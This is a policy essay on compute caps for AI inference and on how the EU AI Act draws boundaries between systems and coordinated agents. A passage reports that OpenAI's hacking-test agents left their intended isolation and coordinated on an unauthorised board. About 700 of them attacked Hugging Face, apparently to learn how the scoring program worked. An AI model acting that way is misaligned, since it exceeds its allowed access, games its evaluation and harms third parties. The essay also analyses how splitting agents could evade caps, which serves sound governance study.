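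Paragraph 12 covers systems that a provider's instructions, contracts and marketing present as useful for almost anything, without consistently limiting their use or excluding high-risk uses. The European Commission would treat the intended purpose of such a system as including high-risk uses, especially feasible and foreseeable ones, which would make the system high-risk. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service would not change this if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

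The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), applies this to products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the legal assistant Harvey. It reads the draft as largely confirming that whoever directs a general tool to a high-risk use bears the burden. But it also sees a new presumption that broadly marketed tools have high-risk purposes, which providers may find hard to rebut because many advertise uses in recruitment or public administration.

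Under paragraph 12, a single system can have a very broad purpose. This is helpful for a cap because a provider that sells one chatbot for letters, homework and computer code could not easily claim that each use involves a separate system.

However, the same paragraph also gives providers a reason to split their products. A provider that wants to keep a product out of the high-risk category has to limit its use clearly and coherently in all its documents. One obvious way is to sell a homework tutor and a coding assistant with narrow instructions, and a separate recruitment tool that accepts the high-risk duties. This would be honest compliance, but under a cap on systems as providers define them, the provider would get three compute allowances instead of one, even if the same model on the same machines served all three products.

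Legal 500 reported on 20 November 2026 that the Commission had not yet adopted the guidelines. They will not be binding even once adopted. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle some of Schnurr's borderline cases.

### A recruitment platform with four tools

The appliedAI Institute's *The hidden first step of AI Act compliance* describes a large organisation that hires staff through one software platform with four AI tools.

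| Tool | Supplier | Treatment under the Act, according to the appliedAI Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Screens CVs | The vendor of the platform | High-risk |
| Analyses video interviews | Another company, through the vendor's platform | High-risk |
| Drafts interview notes with a language model | The organisation itself, as a plug-in | Transparency duties |
| Summarises candidates' feedback | A further vendor, embedded in the platform | Low risk |

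The note-drafting tool uses data from the screening and video tools, and all four belong to a single workflow. How many systems are there?

If purpose decides what counts as a system, there may be just one, because the whole platform serves to recruit people. If each supplier's product is a system, there are four. If the platform's vendor sells the screening, video and feedback tools together under its own brand, there could be two systems, the vendor's package and the organisation's plug-in. Each reading relies on something the Act treats as relevant, and the Act has no general rule for choosing between them.

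The appliedAI Institute doesn't propose one either. It advises organisations to document and justify where they draw the boundaries, and to check that their contracts allocate responsibility clearly. That is sensible advice for risk classification, because an organisation that draws the boundary too broadly applies expensive high-risk requirements to tools that don't need them, and one that draws it too narrowly may overlook a duty. Under an inference cap, companies would have no reason to avoid narrow boundaries, since dividing the platform into four systems would give it four allowances, so an inspector could not rely on their documented judgement in the same way.

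Schnurr describes a similar chain in a hospital. One tool estimates a patient's surgical risk, and its score influences a second tool that suggests doses of anaesthetic and a third that sets off alarms on the ward. A fourth uses the third tool's output to help manage beds and discharges. Four vendors supply the tools, and Schnurr treats them as four systems because each has its own purpose and its own conformity assessment. Yet an update that makes the risk score more accurate can make the ward alarms worse, even though nobody has changed the alarm tool.

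Data flows between the hospital's tools at least as much as between those on the recruitment platform. The hospital has four systems mainly because its vendors assessed them separately. DLA Piper reports that financial firms, too, still struggle to identify the technical limits of their AI systems. Under the draft guidelines, the combined effect of several tools helps determine whether they are high-risk, but this rule concerns risk classes and includes no measure of computation.

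### What a system cap would add together and leave apart

ChatGPT has one provider, one name and one broadly stated purpose, so it is plausibly a single system. A per-system cap would therefore still add together the compute used in millions of unrelated conversations, as a per-model cap does. It would leave out only the compute used when people access the same model through another firm's product.

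A provider near the limit could also get a second allowance much more cheaply than by repeating a pre-training run. It might need only a new product name, instructions and technical documentation. Regulators could probably deal with two chatbots that differ only in their logo, but they would find it harder to object to a legal assistant and a medical one with different instructions and customers, even if both run on the same pool of chips and the provider can move capacity between them within seconds.

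The boundary causes the opposite problem when different companies' agents work together. Suppose a manufacturer, its parts supplier and a freight company each build a purchasing agent on the same model, and the three agents negotiate with each other. Each company has developed its own system for its own purpose, so there are three systems. That may be harmless, but by the same reasoning, one wealthy backer could fund a thousand small firms, each with a research agent under its own name, and have the agents share their findings on a common server. Together, the agents could run at a thousand times the limit without breaking the rule. A per-model cap would at least count all agents that use the same model toward one total.

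Unlike the thousand firms, some groups of agents may form without a plan. Schnurr notes that agentic systems can take on tasks that nobody chose to assign to them, and finds the rule on changes of purpose in Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to systems whose "effective purpose" emerges from their own behaviour. An agent with permission to hire other agents online could become part of a large joint effort that none of the providers' documents mention. If those documents set the boundaries of each system, the compute used by the whole effort would not be added up.

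A deeper difficulty is that a system's intended purpose has little to do with its speed. According to the European Parliament's summary, the Act regulates systems by the risks of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A small program that ranks job applicants can be a high-risk system, while a research assistant running on 100,000 chips may not be. Legislators chose purpose as a boundary because it helps them decide which safeguards a use needs, and they had no reason to make it track how much computation goes toward a single goal.

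### What an anti-avoidance rule would have to specify

A supporter of the system cap can reply that legislators are used to this sort of evasion. Competition authorities, for example, add up the turnover of companies under common control when they decide whether a merger is large enough to review. A cap could likewise start from the systems that providers define, and let an authority combine several of them when counting them separately would defeat the cap's purpose.

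This works well against the provider that divides its chatbot into three products, but a rule that also catches the thousand research firms is harder to draft. A rule based on common ownership would group the three products, but it would also group a company's translation app with its spam filter, and it would miss agents with unrelated owners. A rule based on exchange of outputs would catch the research agents, but also two office assistants that email each other to arrange a meeting. It would therefore have to specify how much exchange is enough, and whether the systems must also be working toward a common goal.

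A rule against avoiding the cap by dividing a system would have to say whether motive matters. If an authority must prove that someone divided a system to escape the cap, agents that cooperate for ordinary business reasons can exceed it together. If the authority need only show that the systems work as one, the rule applies to any group of systems that does, even if no one was trying to avoid the cap.

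Evidence of cooperation may be spread over many companies, so the burden of proof could decide most cases. Keep the Future Human, in its definitions for compute accounting, includes any earlier computation that could physically have influenced a later one unless there is a clear reason to believe the two are independent. A legislator could adapt this presumption and require providers to show that their systems work separately. OpenAI could perhaps show this for ordinary chats from its own records, but a small firm whose agent deals with strangers' agents would know much less about where its outputs go.

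Someone would also have to add up the group's computation. Under the amended Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and services must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Companies that breach their obligations under the article risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Legal 500. Legislators could extend these agreements to cover records of computation. But the agreements are between a provider and its suppliers, and the thousand research firms don't supply one another. The company that supplies their shared model may not notice the connection either. Schnurr thinks it is difficult or even impossible for a provider with many customers to monitor every use through its programming interface. The rule would need to name a party to keep the total and say whose agents must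 slow down when the group exceeds the limit.

Finally, agents might work together for only ten minutes and then never exchange another message. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks on whether many small software updates have added up to a substantial modification. Similar checks could find a group of agents that stays together for months, but they would come too late for one that exceeds a speed limit for an afternoon. An authority would need to know when several systems start and stop counting as one.

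If legislators settled all of this, the authority would decide which computations to add together by looking at how they interact and for how long. Inspectors could still use the provider's definition of its system to identify a company to contact and make a first estimate of the total, but that definition would no longer determine whether the company had exceeded the cap.

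## The case for counting connected computation instead of a legal unit

An authority that groups AI systems by how they interact could count computation without using legal units. It would start from a single output, such as a chatbot's answer or an agent's message, and add up all the computation that influenced it, regardless of which models, products or companies it came from. *Keep the Future Human* describes this method in Appendix A as an example of how an exact tally could work.

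### Tracing an output back to its causes

The appendix begins with the *compute causal graph*, a set of linked computations. For a given output of an AI model, the graph contains every digital computation that, with a different result, could have changed that output. For a chatbot's answer, this includes the operations that produced the answer, any processing of the user's files, the preparation of the training data and the training itself. If another AI model generated some of the training data, the graph also includes the computation that produced that data, and so on back through earlier models.

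The tracing stops where a human has significantly changed the input. If a novelist thoroughly rewrites a chapter drafted by a chatbot and then gives it to a translation model, the graph for the translation would not include the chatbot's computation.

Often nobody will know whether an earlier computation affected a later one. Under Aguirre's presumption, the two then count as connected unless there is a clear reason to think they are independent.

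*Output Compute* is the total number of operations in an output's graph, including the training of every network involved. The limit of 10^27 FLOP applies to this total. The limit on speed applies to the *Inference Compute Rate*, which is how fast Output Compute grows over a series of outputs:

*Inference Compute Rate = compute used to produce the next output ÷ time between the two outputs*

Suppose a model took 10^25 FLOP to train and spends 10^15 FLOP on each answer in a conversation, with ten seconds between answers. The Output Compute of every answer includes the training compute, but it rises by only 10^15 FLOP from one answer to the next. It therefore grows at 10^14 FLOP/s, a millionth of Aguirre's cap.

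Legislators would need to fix the formula before putting it in a statute. Suppose an agent opens a report that another AI used 10^22 FLOP to write last month. The agent's next message, sent ten seconds after its previous one, depends on all of that computation. The formula, read literally, gives a rate of 10^21 FLOP/s, ten times the cap, although no chip ran unusually fast. Legislators could avoid this by counting only the operations performed in a fixed recent period, such as the past hour, and dividing by the length of that period. The separate limit on Output Compute would still cover the older computation.

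### Two users, two agents and an editor

Suppose Ana and Ben each chat with the same model at the pace above. Nothing in Ben's chat can change Ana's answers, so the two chats count separately, each at 10^14 FLOP/s. The same would be true with ten million users. Their answers all depend on the same training, but training doesn't raise the rate.

Suppose two agents working on a joint task replace the two people. Every ten seconds, each agent reads the other's latest message and spends 10^15 FLOP writing its own. Each new message depends on the recent work of both agents, so the rate for either one is 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s. With a hundred agents that all influence one another, the rate would be 10^16 FLOP/s, even if every agent had a different provider.

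Influence can also run one way. If the first agent reads the second's messages but never replies, the first agent's rate includes the work of both, while the second's includes only its own. The method therefore gives each output its own total instead of sorting agents into groups, and the same operation can count toward many totals. Nobody has to decide when several systems become one or when they separate again, because two agents that cooperate for ten minutes have higher rates for about that long.

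Finally, if a human editor sits between the two agents and substantially rewrites every message before passing it on, the tracing stops at her edits, and each agent's rate includes only its own work. If she only corrects the punctuation, both agents' work still counts.

She also slows the agents down. If they wait ten minutes for each round of edits, their combined 2 × 10^15 FLOP per round averages about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is less than a single agent used when running alone at full pace. The human cut-off therefore matters most when agents do a lot of computation between edits, for example when they spend a day on research and produce a one-page memo.

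### Why this unit suits the purpose of the cap

Aguirre's concern about superintelligence is partly about many AIs working together. He argues that once AI reaches expert level, many such systems would probably amount to a superintelligence if they ran in parallel at high speed and shared what they learned far more efficiently than people can. He compares the person in charge of them to a chief executive whose whole staff works a hundred times faster than she does. A cap meant to prevent this kind of superintelligence has to count systems together when they communicate.

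Causal counting includes connected computation regardless of who owns the agents or what their instructions say. If a thousand small firms had their research agents share findings on a common server, the rate for each agent that used the findings would include the computation that produced them. A company would gain nothing by training a near-identical second model or selling its chatbot under three names, as long as the parts still worked together.

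Causal counting would also let legislators restrain a single large project without restricting a popular chatbot, which a cap on each model can't do. They could set the limit to suit the project, because no user's letters or homework would come near it. Countries could also adopt the method without first agreeing on what a model or a system is.

Aguirre himself gives a reason to doubt that all connected computation is equally dangerous. He accepts that a network of weaker AIs might become superhuman, but he expects it to be much more manageable than one giant neural network if its designers make it possible to interpret and monitor. People can read messages that agents exchange in plain language, unlike the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network. The Inference Compute Rate counts computation the same way for both kinds of connection.

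### Following the links in practice

Nobody can see all the connections between AI computations. OpenAI could record which of its own agents exchange messages, but when one of them posts text on a public website, OpenAI can't tell which other AIs read it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), a paper that considers inference compute an insufficient basis for regulating advanced agents, describes a similar difficulty, in which one agent can store an intermediate result that a different agent later retrieves, with no indication that it came from an earlier inference run.

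Aguirre proposes that companies begin with good-faith quarterly estimates and later label each model output with its FLOP and FLOP/s, along with cryptographic proof that the figures are correct. An agent's software could then add the figures on incoming messages to its own. But if two messages drew on the same report, each total would include the report's computation, and adding them would count it twice. To prevent this, the labels would have to include identifiers for the computations as well as totals. Someone could also copy the text without its label.

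Regulators face a milder form of this problem with training. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that a developer who buys answers from another company's closed model often can't know how much computation produced them. They would accept reasonable estimates, such as ones based on the market price of compute, in an itemised report that an auditor can check. This is workable for a training run that takes months, but it would help much less with a limit on speed, because an agent may start reading another agent's messages at any moment, and an estimate in the next report would arrive too late to slow it down.

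A second objection is that the graph could connect nearly everything. Two strangers' agents may use the same software library, parts of which an AI wrote, and search a web to which both add text. Under Aguirre's presumption, each could have influenced the other. The objection is serious for the limit on total compute, but weaker for the limit on speed if the count covers only the past hour, because most shared software and text is older than that. Live services would still be a problem. If ten million agents use a search engine that continually learns from their queries, a short causal path may connect any two of them.

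Casper and colleagues suggest limiting the total by leaving out the computation behind open resources, partly because records of where those resources came from are inconsistent. To prevent abuse, regulators might still count anything the developer released shortly beforehand, for example within six months. An inference cap could use a similar exemption for old public material. The exemption should not cover new posts, because agents could otherwise coordinate on a public forum and claim that everything they read there was an open resource.

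### How much a human has to change

The human cut-off is harder to repair because it depends on the word "significant". A person who only approves messages changes nothing, so approval alone should not stop the tracing. Aguirre worries elsewhere in the essay that people in charge of advanced AI will end up just clicking "yes, go ahead". The case is less clear when an editor rewords every sentence of one agent's plan before it goes to a second agent, but keeps the plan itself. The second agent's actions would still depend on the first agent's plan.

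A stricter rule could require the person to change the substance of the messages. Inspectors would then have to compare messages before and after editing and decide whether an edit such as a new deadline in a ten-page plan changes the substance. A company near the cap would also have a reason to hire people to make just enough changes to satisfy the rule.

Appendix A's rule on discarded work has a related problem. If a developer trains several models and discards many of them based on human judgement, the discarded models don't count toward the compute of the model it keeps. This fits poorly with the causal test, because the result of a discarded trial could have changed the final output. If that trial had turned out better, the developer might have kept its model instead.

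The rule covers trained models, but a company could argue that it should apply to inference too. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* observes that many agents can run the same randomised search in parallel, which makes it more likely that one of them will solve the task. It also makes it more likely that one will exploit a loophole and break a critical constraint. The agents need not communicate. If a program picks the best of a thousand attempts, all thousand count because its choice depends on them. But if an employee picks the best one, the company could claim that only the chosen attempt counts, and so do up to a thousand times as much work as the cap would otherwise allow.

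Casper and colleagues oppose leaving discarded branches out of training totals because developers could use the exclusion to hide much of their work. The same reasoning supports counting every attempt at a task, no matter who chooses between them. Aguirre's rule would then have to be dropped, or at least not extended to inference.

### The cluster as an approximation

For everyday use, Aguirre offers a much simpler method. When a single neural network runs inference at a steady rate, the Inference Compute Rate is roughly the total speed of the cluster that runs it, meaning the group of chips that a fast network joins so they can work as one machine.

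The approximation is accurate if the whole cluster works on one series of outputs, but commercial clusters rarely do. Suppose a cluster running at 10^18 FLOP/s serves 10,000 people in separate chats. Each chat has a rate of about 10^14 FLOP/s under the causal definition, but the approximation gives 10^18 FLOP/s, ten thousand times higher. The approximation has the main fault of a cap on each model, because it adds together unrelated users whom the causal definition separates. A big enough data centre would exceed the cap even if its users were all doing small, unrelated tasks.

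The approximation can also be far too low. If agents in two data centres exchange messages all day, their work counts as one computation under the causal definition, but an estimate based on the speed of either cluster covers only half of it.

An earlier draft of the essay helps explain why it includes both methods. In that draft, Aguirre proposed limiting inference with a given neural network to 10 petaFLOP/s (10^16 FLOP/s). Governments could start with the cluster by limiting how many chips may communicate at high bandwidth (exchange a lot of data per second). For a more precise limit, they could trace causes by requiring a minimum time between successive computations whenever the computation that led to the next one exceeded a threshold.

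The two methods could also work together, although Aguirre doesn't propose this. If an output depends only on recent work inside one cluster, the rate of computation behind it can't exceed the cluster's speed. Inspectors could therefore clear any isolated cluster slower than the cap without tracing anything. The operator of a faster cluster would have to show from its records that its users' sessions are separate. Only a few very large sites would then need the difficult accounting, but this approach would miss agents that cooperate across many smaller clusters, each below the cap.

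### Building the limit into chips

*Keep the Future Human* also proposes enforcing the cap through the chips, which would in practice make the cluster the counting unit. If each chip's list of permitted connections limited clusters to 100,000 H100s, a cluster's combined peak speed would stay just under 10^20 FLOP/s.

Licences for a set amount of computation are another way to limit its speed. A "governor", by default the company that sells the chips, would renew them. If each licence covered 10^22 FLOP and the governor renewed it at most once every 100 seconds, the average speed could not exceed 10^20 FLOP/s. The governor could also stop a model by withholding the next licence.

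The extra verification for clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would require operators to send data on each cluster's activity to the governor and regularly obtain permission to continue. Aguirre estimates that this speed takes about 1,000 H100 chips, or about 100 of the newer B200s, costing about $5 million in total.

The US government has already based a legal requirement on computing clusters. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports from cloud companies with clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of network bandwidth. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025, but it shows that lawmakers can define a cluster with two numbers.

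Speed and bandwidth may not be enough to define a cluster. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) criticises reporting thresholds that define a cluster only by computing speed. Some chips, such as the 80-gigabyte version of the A100, have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them can hold a large model and stay below the threshold. The paper favours a threshold of 4,000 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, usually 17 or more specialised chips. It discusses training, but a model also has to fit in memory when it runs, so the same weakness could affect the supervision of inference.

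### Agents in separate clusters

Limits on connections work better against training than against cooperating agents. Machines training one model together have to exchange updates about as large as the model itself, while agents exchange text, which is much less data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on this difference. It proposes small groups of chips, called pods, with fast connections inside and slow ones between them. The slow connections would make training take perhaps a hundred times longer but still let pods exchange the inputs and outputs of inference quickly. Very small pods could also prevent inference on especially large models, but smaller models in different pods could still work together.

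They would need very little bandwidth to do so. Ansari describes a proposal to limit each chip's communication outside its pod to less than one gigabyte per second. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second sends roughly 400 bytes, so a one-gigabyte-per-second link could carry the messages of more than two million agents. *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026), a study of the energy and memory that teams of agents use, found that the text agents sent one another accounted for less than 0.25% of the energy of their work. It also found that many common ways of organising a team of ten needed only eight to ten links between agents. A limit tight enough to stop such teams would also stop ordinary customers from receiving answers.

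*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) acknowledges that someone could split a training run into many smaller tasks that each stay within the cluster limit but together exceed the threshold. Inference is easier to split this way because agents can work for long periods between messages. Under the hardware version, every cluster could therefore comply with the cap while together they still ran the large, fast groups of AIs that Aguirre fears.

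### Whether the hardware is ready

Aguirre believes existing chips have the hardware features needed for a first version. Ansari is more sceptical after rating 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware. He classes networking limits built into chips as speculative, though he thinks regulators could limit cluster size sooner by using external infrastructure. Meters that count a chip's operations still need research and development. H100 chips contain counters, but these are designed for finding faults, and software can access them, so a determined owner might tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

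Larger clusters are also harder to verify. A chip can use a protected area to prove to an outsider what it is running, but Ansari reports that current versions don't support work spread over several AI chips. An outsider who could check only one chip at a time would learn little about what a cluster of 1,000 was running.

Cloud companies already keep billing records of how many chips each customer uses and for how long, and Ansari rates these records as ready for use. But each company's records cover only its own customers and leave out machines that firms run on their own premises. The records could support a first estimate of each cluster's speed, but they could not show which agents in different clusters influence one another.

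Governments may object even if the technology works. Ansari expects many of them to reject a system in which someone abroad can slow down or switch off their chips. Aguirre concedes that the scheme would meet resistance over privacy and surveillance, and that within a country it would resemble nationalising computation. He partly addresses this by requiring several governors to approve each licence, so that no single one controls it. Ansari writes that others have suggested similar ways to share this power between countries, but that nobody has yet designed one in detail.

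## Whether the law treats coordinated agents as one system

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI, examines how the agents worked together. The test was supposed to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

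An inspector applying an inference cap to this episode could count the agents in at least three ways: each of the 1,200 as a separate system, everything connected through the board as one system, or the 700 attackers as one system and each of the others as a separate system. The first count would give the group 1,200 compute allowances.

### Agents within the existing definitions

The EU AI Act does not define an AI agent. The main official statement on agents is the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for the Act. The Commission notes that people use the term inconsistently but broadly agree that an agent can take in information from its environment and act on it, for example by calling another program. Some people use "agentic AI" for more sophisticated arrangements of several agents, but how the two terms relate is still changing.

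The European Commission concludes that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model "are sufficient to cover AI agents". The ban on harmful manipulation, for instance, applies to agents, and those that qualify as high-risk systems will have to meet the same safety requirements as other high-risk systems. The Commission calls its thinking "only preliminary at this stage" because agents are recent and developing quickly. Its AI Office has invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents.

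The definition of an AI system leaves open how many systems a group of agents forms. Each of OpenAI's 1,200 agents could meet it, and so could the whole test set-up.

The phrase "designed to operate" in the definition helps somewhat, because it suggests that somebody designed the system as a unit. This fits a customer-service product in which one agent plans the work and hands it to ten others. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief by Maartje Nugteren for the Quebec AI institute Mila, points out that many AI products already delegate tasks internally under a single provider's control. The phrase fits the 700 attackers poorly, because OpenAI meant its agents to work separately and nobody designed the group they formed.

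### When the Commission would treat several systems as one

The draft classification guidelines of May 2026 come closer to a rule for groups. They concern Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses of AI in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. A system intended for one of these uses is normally high-risk, but Article 6(3) lets its provider claim an exemption if the system has only a minor role, such as performing a narrow procedural task or preparing material for an assessment that someone else will make. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

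A developer could exploit this by dividing a product into small parts. The European Commission gives the example of a program that sorts university applications by level of study, without judging the applicants. Its provider could claim the exemption because sorting is a narrow procedural task. A developer could build an admissions tool from one agent that sorts applications, another that extracts grades and a third that searches for missing documents. Each agent might qualify for the exemption alone, even if together they determined which applicants the admissions staff considered first.

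Under paragraph 75 of the draft, the European Commission would treat several AI systems as a single system when classifying risk if they form part of a more complex one and their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. The parts would lose any exemption they could have claimed separately. The same would apply to agents that "coordinate and interact through linked actions", provided they together serve an intended high-risk purpose.

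This would probably settle much of the dispute about the four-tool recruitment platform that the appliedAI Institute describes. The tools that screen CVs and analyse video interviews both influence who gets a job, so they would count as one system for classification even though different companies supply them. The plug-in that drafts interview notes would probably be part of that system too, because it uses their data and recruiters may rely on the notes. The tool that summarises candidates' feedback could remain separate if nobody uses it to choose between applicants.

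A rule against dividing a system to avoid a cap would have to specify whether an authority must prove the developer's motive. Paragraph 75 doesn't require that proof, although the European Commission wants to prevent circumvention. The authority would look at what the parts do together. Motive matters later, when the authority considers penalties, because paragraph 117 allows it to fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules.

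A person who works between two agents would not necessarily separate them either. Under paragraph 70, human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose falls under Annex III, although it can help show that the system's task is minor. The screening and video tools would therefore still count as one system if a recruiter approved every step. Under Aguirre's causal method, a person who substantially rewrites one agent's output ends its connection to the next agent. A cap that followed the Commission's approach would avoid arguments over how much rewriting is enough, but it could also count agents as one system when they wait days for a person to do most of the work.

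### What counts as genuinely separable

The draft lets some connected parts stay outside the combined system. Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function linked to a high-risk system can keep its exemption if it is "genuinely separable" and doesn't structure or supply outputs that materially influence an individual case. A function falls outside the high-risk rules altogether if it is genuinely separable, its provider put it into service independently, and it doesn't contribute to a high-risk purpose.

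The European Commission doesn't define "genuinely separable". If the university's admissions agents send foreign-language essays to a translation agent, that agent is separable in a technical sense, because the university could replace it with a competitor's in an afternoon. But if the staff judge applicants from its translations, it influences every case it handles and can't keep an exemption under paragraph 76. A spam filter on the admissions mailbox has a better claim to the exemption, unless it deletes a genuine application.

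In both examples, the agent's influence on the decision matters more than how easily someone could detach it. That makes sense for classification, because a mistranslated essay can harm an applicant even if the agent that translated it is detachable. The same test would be harder to apply to a cap when systems share components. If the translation agent serves 300 universities at once, it could belong to 300 high-risk systems without difficulty. But an inspector measuring the speed of one university's system would need to know what share of the agent's computation to include, and the draft has no rule for dividing it.

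Paragraph 90 is stricter about agents, perhaps by accident. Under it, a system loses the exemption in two situations. The first repeats the test in paragraph 75. The second is when the system belongs to "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", and here the European Commission leaves out the condition that they must jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, paragraph 90 would remove the exemption from the agent that sorts applications merely because it was connected to other agents, even if it was separable under paragraph 76.

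The Commission probably doesn't intend this. Paragraph 90 refers to paragraph 72, which concerns the evaluation of natural persons, but apparently should refer to paragraph 75. The literal reading would also have a limited effect, because only systems with a use listed in Annex III need the exemption. Paragraph 90 therefore could not turn a hundred connected coding agents into a high-risk system.

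### Agents without a high-risk purpose

The European Commission expressly limits its guidelines to high-risk classification, so its rule for treating coordinated agents as one system applies only there. A company whose agents count as one system for that purpose could still argue that it has ten systems under another part of the Act.

The rule also requires an intended purpose that falls under Annex III, which has no entry for writing software, ordering parts or doing scientific research. The hundred coding agents, the three purchasing agents and the thousand small firms' research agents would therefore remain separate systems, however closely they worked together. So would the agents that attacked Hugging Face, even leaving aside that OpenAI was testing them internally. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring program worked, which is neither a use OpenAI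 intended nor one Annex III lists.

Adding research to Annex III might not be enough, because the test in paragraph 75 is whether the combination influences an "individual decision". That phrase fits a decision about a job application or a visa. Aguirre's cap is meant to restrain projects like a group of agents spending a month designing a better AI model, which may run thousands of experiments without deciding anybody's case.

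Timing is another difficulty, because under paragraph 78 a provider assesses the intended use before it places the system on the market or puts it into service. The classification applies even if nobody ever uses the system. Paragraph 75 likewise refers to components that someone has configured for a high-risk use, and agents that find each other online a month after release have no such configuration. A company that later connects them could become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 if the purpose is recruitment, but not if it is research.

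The rule can treat the same general-purpose agents as one system for one task and as separate systems for another. Under paragraph 12 of the draft, an agent that its provider markets for almost any use counts as having high-risk purposes. Suppose a company uses two such agents from different providers to screen job applicants together. Their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, so the agents form one system. If the company then has them write software together, their actions no longer serve that purpose, and the rule no longer gives a reason to treat them as one system. This makes little difference to classification, because each agent is already high-risk. Under a per-system cap, however, the pair's allowance would double when it switched tasks, although the chips and their speed stayed the same.

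Legislators could keep the Commission's functional test but drop its requirement of a high-risk purpose, so that a cap treats agents as one system whenever their linked actions serve a common end. The Commission's rule needs that requirement to stay narrow, because classification brings duties however small the system is. A cap has no effect until a group of agents approaches the limit, so counting two office assistants that arrange a meeting as one system would do no harm, since they use so little computation. Long chains of loosely connected agents would be harder to handle, because they could reach the limit together even if most of them had contributed almost nothing to the others' work.

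### Component makers and the case against splitting

*Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), by the software trade association BSA, is the most direct criticism of the single-system rule. BSA objects that the maker of a low-risk component could become subject to high-risk obligations because another company, further down the supply chain, built the component into a high-risk tool. The component's maker may not control that decision or even know about it. BSA argues that Article 25 already makes the company that changes a system's purpose responsible for the result.

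Paragraph 75 alone can be consistent with Article 25. It treats the combination as one system but doesn't identify the provider, so the company that assembled the parts could be responsible for the whole system. The wording of paragraph 90 supports BSA better, because it classifies the component itself as high-risk. The provider is supposed to make its assessment before release, but a developer that releases a document sorter in March can't assess a recruitment platform that a customer will build around it in September.

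BSA also considers the boundaries unworkable. It criticises the term "genuinely separable" and the test of whether a component contributes to a high-risk purpose, and it warns that "material influence" could extend to an entire business process or platform. A recruiter might use AI to search email, schedule interviews and check salary data before making an offer. Each tool could affect the decision slightly, and the draft sets no minimum level of influence for a tool to be included. One or two examples from the Commission would help with familiar products such as these, but would help less with agents that choose different tools for each task.

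The main argument for the rule is that without it, the Article 6(3) exemption would reward companies for dividing their products. *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, interprets the draft as preventing this, with only a limited exception for separable components. Horion, a lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, calls the clarification "particularly helpful" as agentic set-ups become more common. Nugteren, who also works at Microsoft AI, welcomes the step against circumvention too, so not everyone in the software industry shares BSA's view.

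The anti-avoidance argument is strongest when one company divides its own product, since that company controls every part and can easily assess the whole. BSA's objection applies best to parts from companies that have never dealt with each other. The Commission could largely address both concerns by treating the combination as one system and making whoever assembles it responsible. BSA asks for something close to this when it requests that paragraphs 75, 76 and 90 follow Article 25.

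A cap would place a heavier burden on suppliers than risk classification does. For risk classification, a component maker can prepare much of its technical documentation once and give it to every customer. Under a cap on the combined system, it might have to slow its component down for one customer because that customer's other agents were busy, then speed it up again an hour later. The assembler could more easily keep the system under the cap, since it can send fewer requests to every supplier. It would still need each supplier to report how much computation a request used, and to do so quickly enough for the assembler to react.

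Uncertain system boundaries would also cause more problems under a compute cap than under the high-risk rules. A company unsure whether its email search belongs to a high-risk system can include it and do some extra paperwork. Under a cap, including the same tool might force the company to slow the rest of the system to stay within the limit.

### Agents under separate control

Sometimes no one assembles the agents into a system. Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol are shared technical rules for connecting agents with each other and with outside tools, and they let agents from different providers work together without either provider planning it. Nugteren sees this as the main gap in paragraph 75, which covers a configuration that serves a single high-risk purpose but not the risks that arise when agents under separate control interact and no individual configuration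 has such a purpose.

Nugteren is concerned with harm rather than the amount of computation, and her evidence only partly supports a cap. She cites an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when the models worked separately. This is a good reason not to judge each model only by itself. But the experiment studied adversaries who combine models deliberately, so it provides little evidence of how often agents would form a dangerous combination unprompted.

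She also cites the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion in market value within minutes, though no single program malfunctioned. A limit near Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s would not have prevented it, because trading programs of that period needed far less computation. Interacting systems can therefore be dangerous well below such a cap, and counting them as one system would help only with dangers that grow with the amount of computation.

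The Act recognises that AI systems affect one another, since Article 72(2) requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse interactions with other AI systems when monitoring them after release. Nugteren objects that each provider sees only its own side of an interaction and has no established way to share what it finds. Incident reporting is also divided, because providers of general-purpose models report serious incidents to the AI Office and providers of high-risk systems report them to national authorities. The AI Office's new powers over systems built on their provider's own model should reduce this division for a company such as OpenAI, but they do much less to reduce it for a group that includes several companies' agents.

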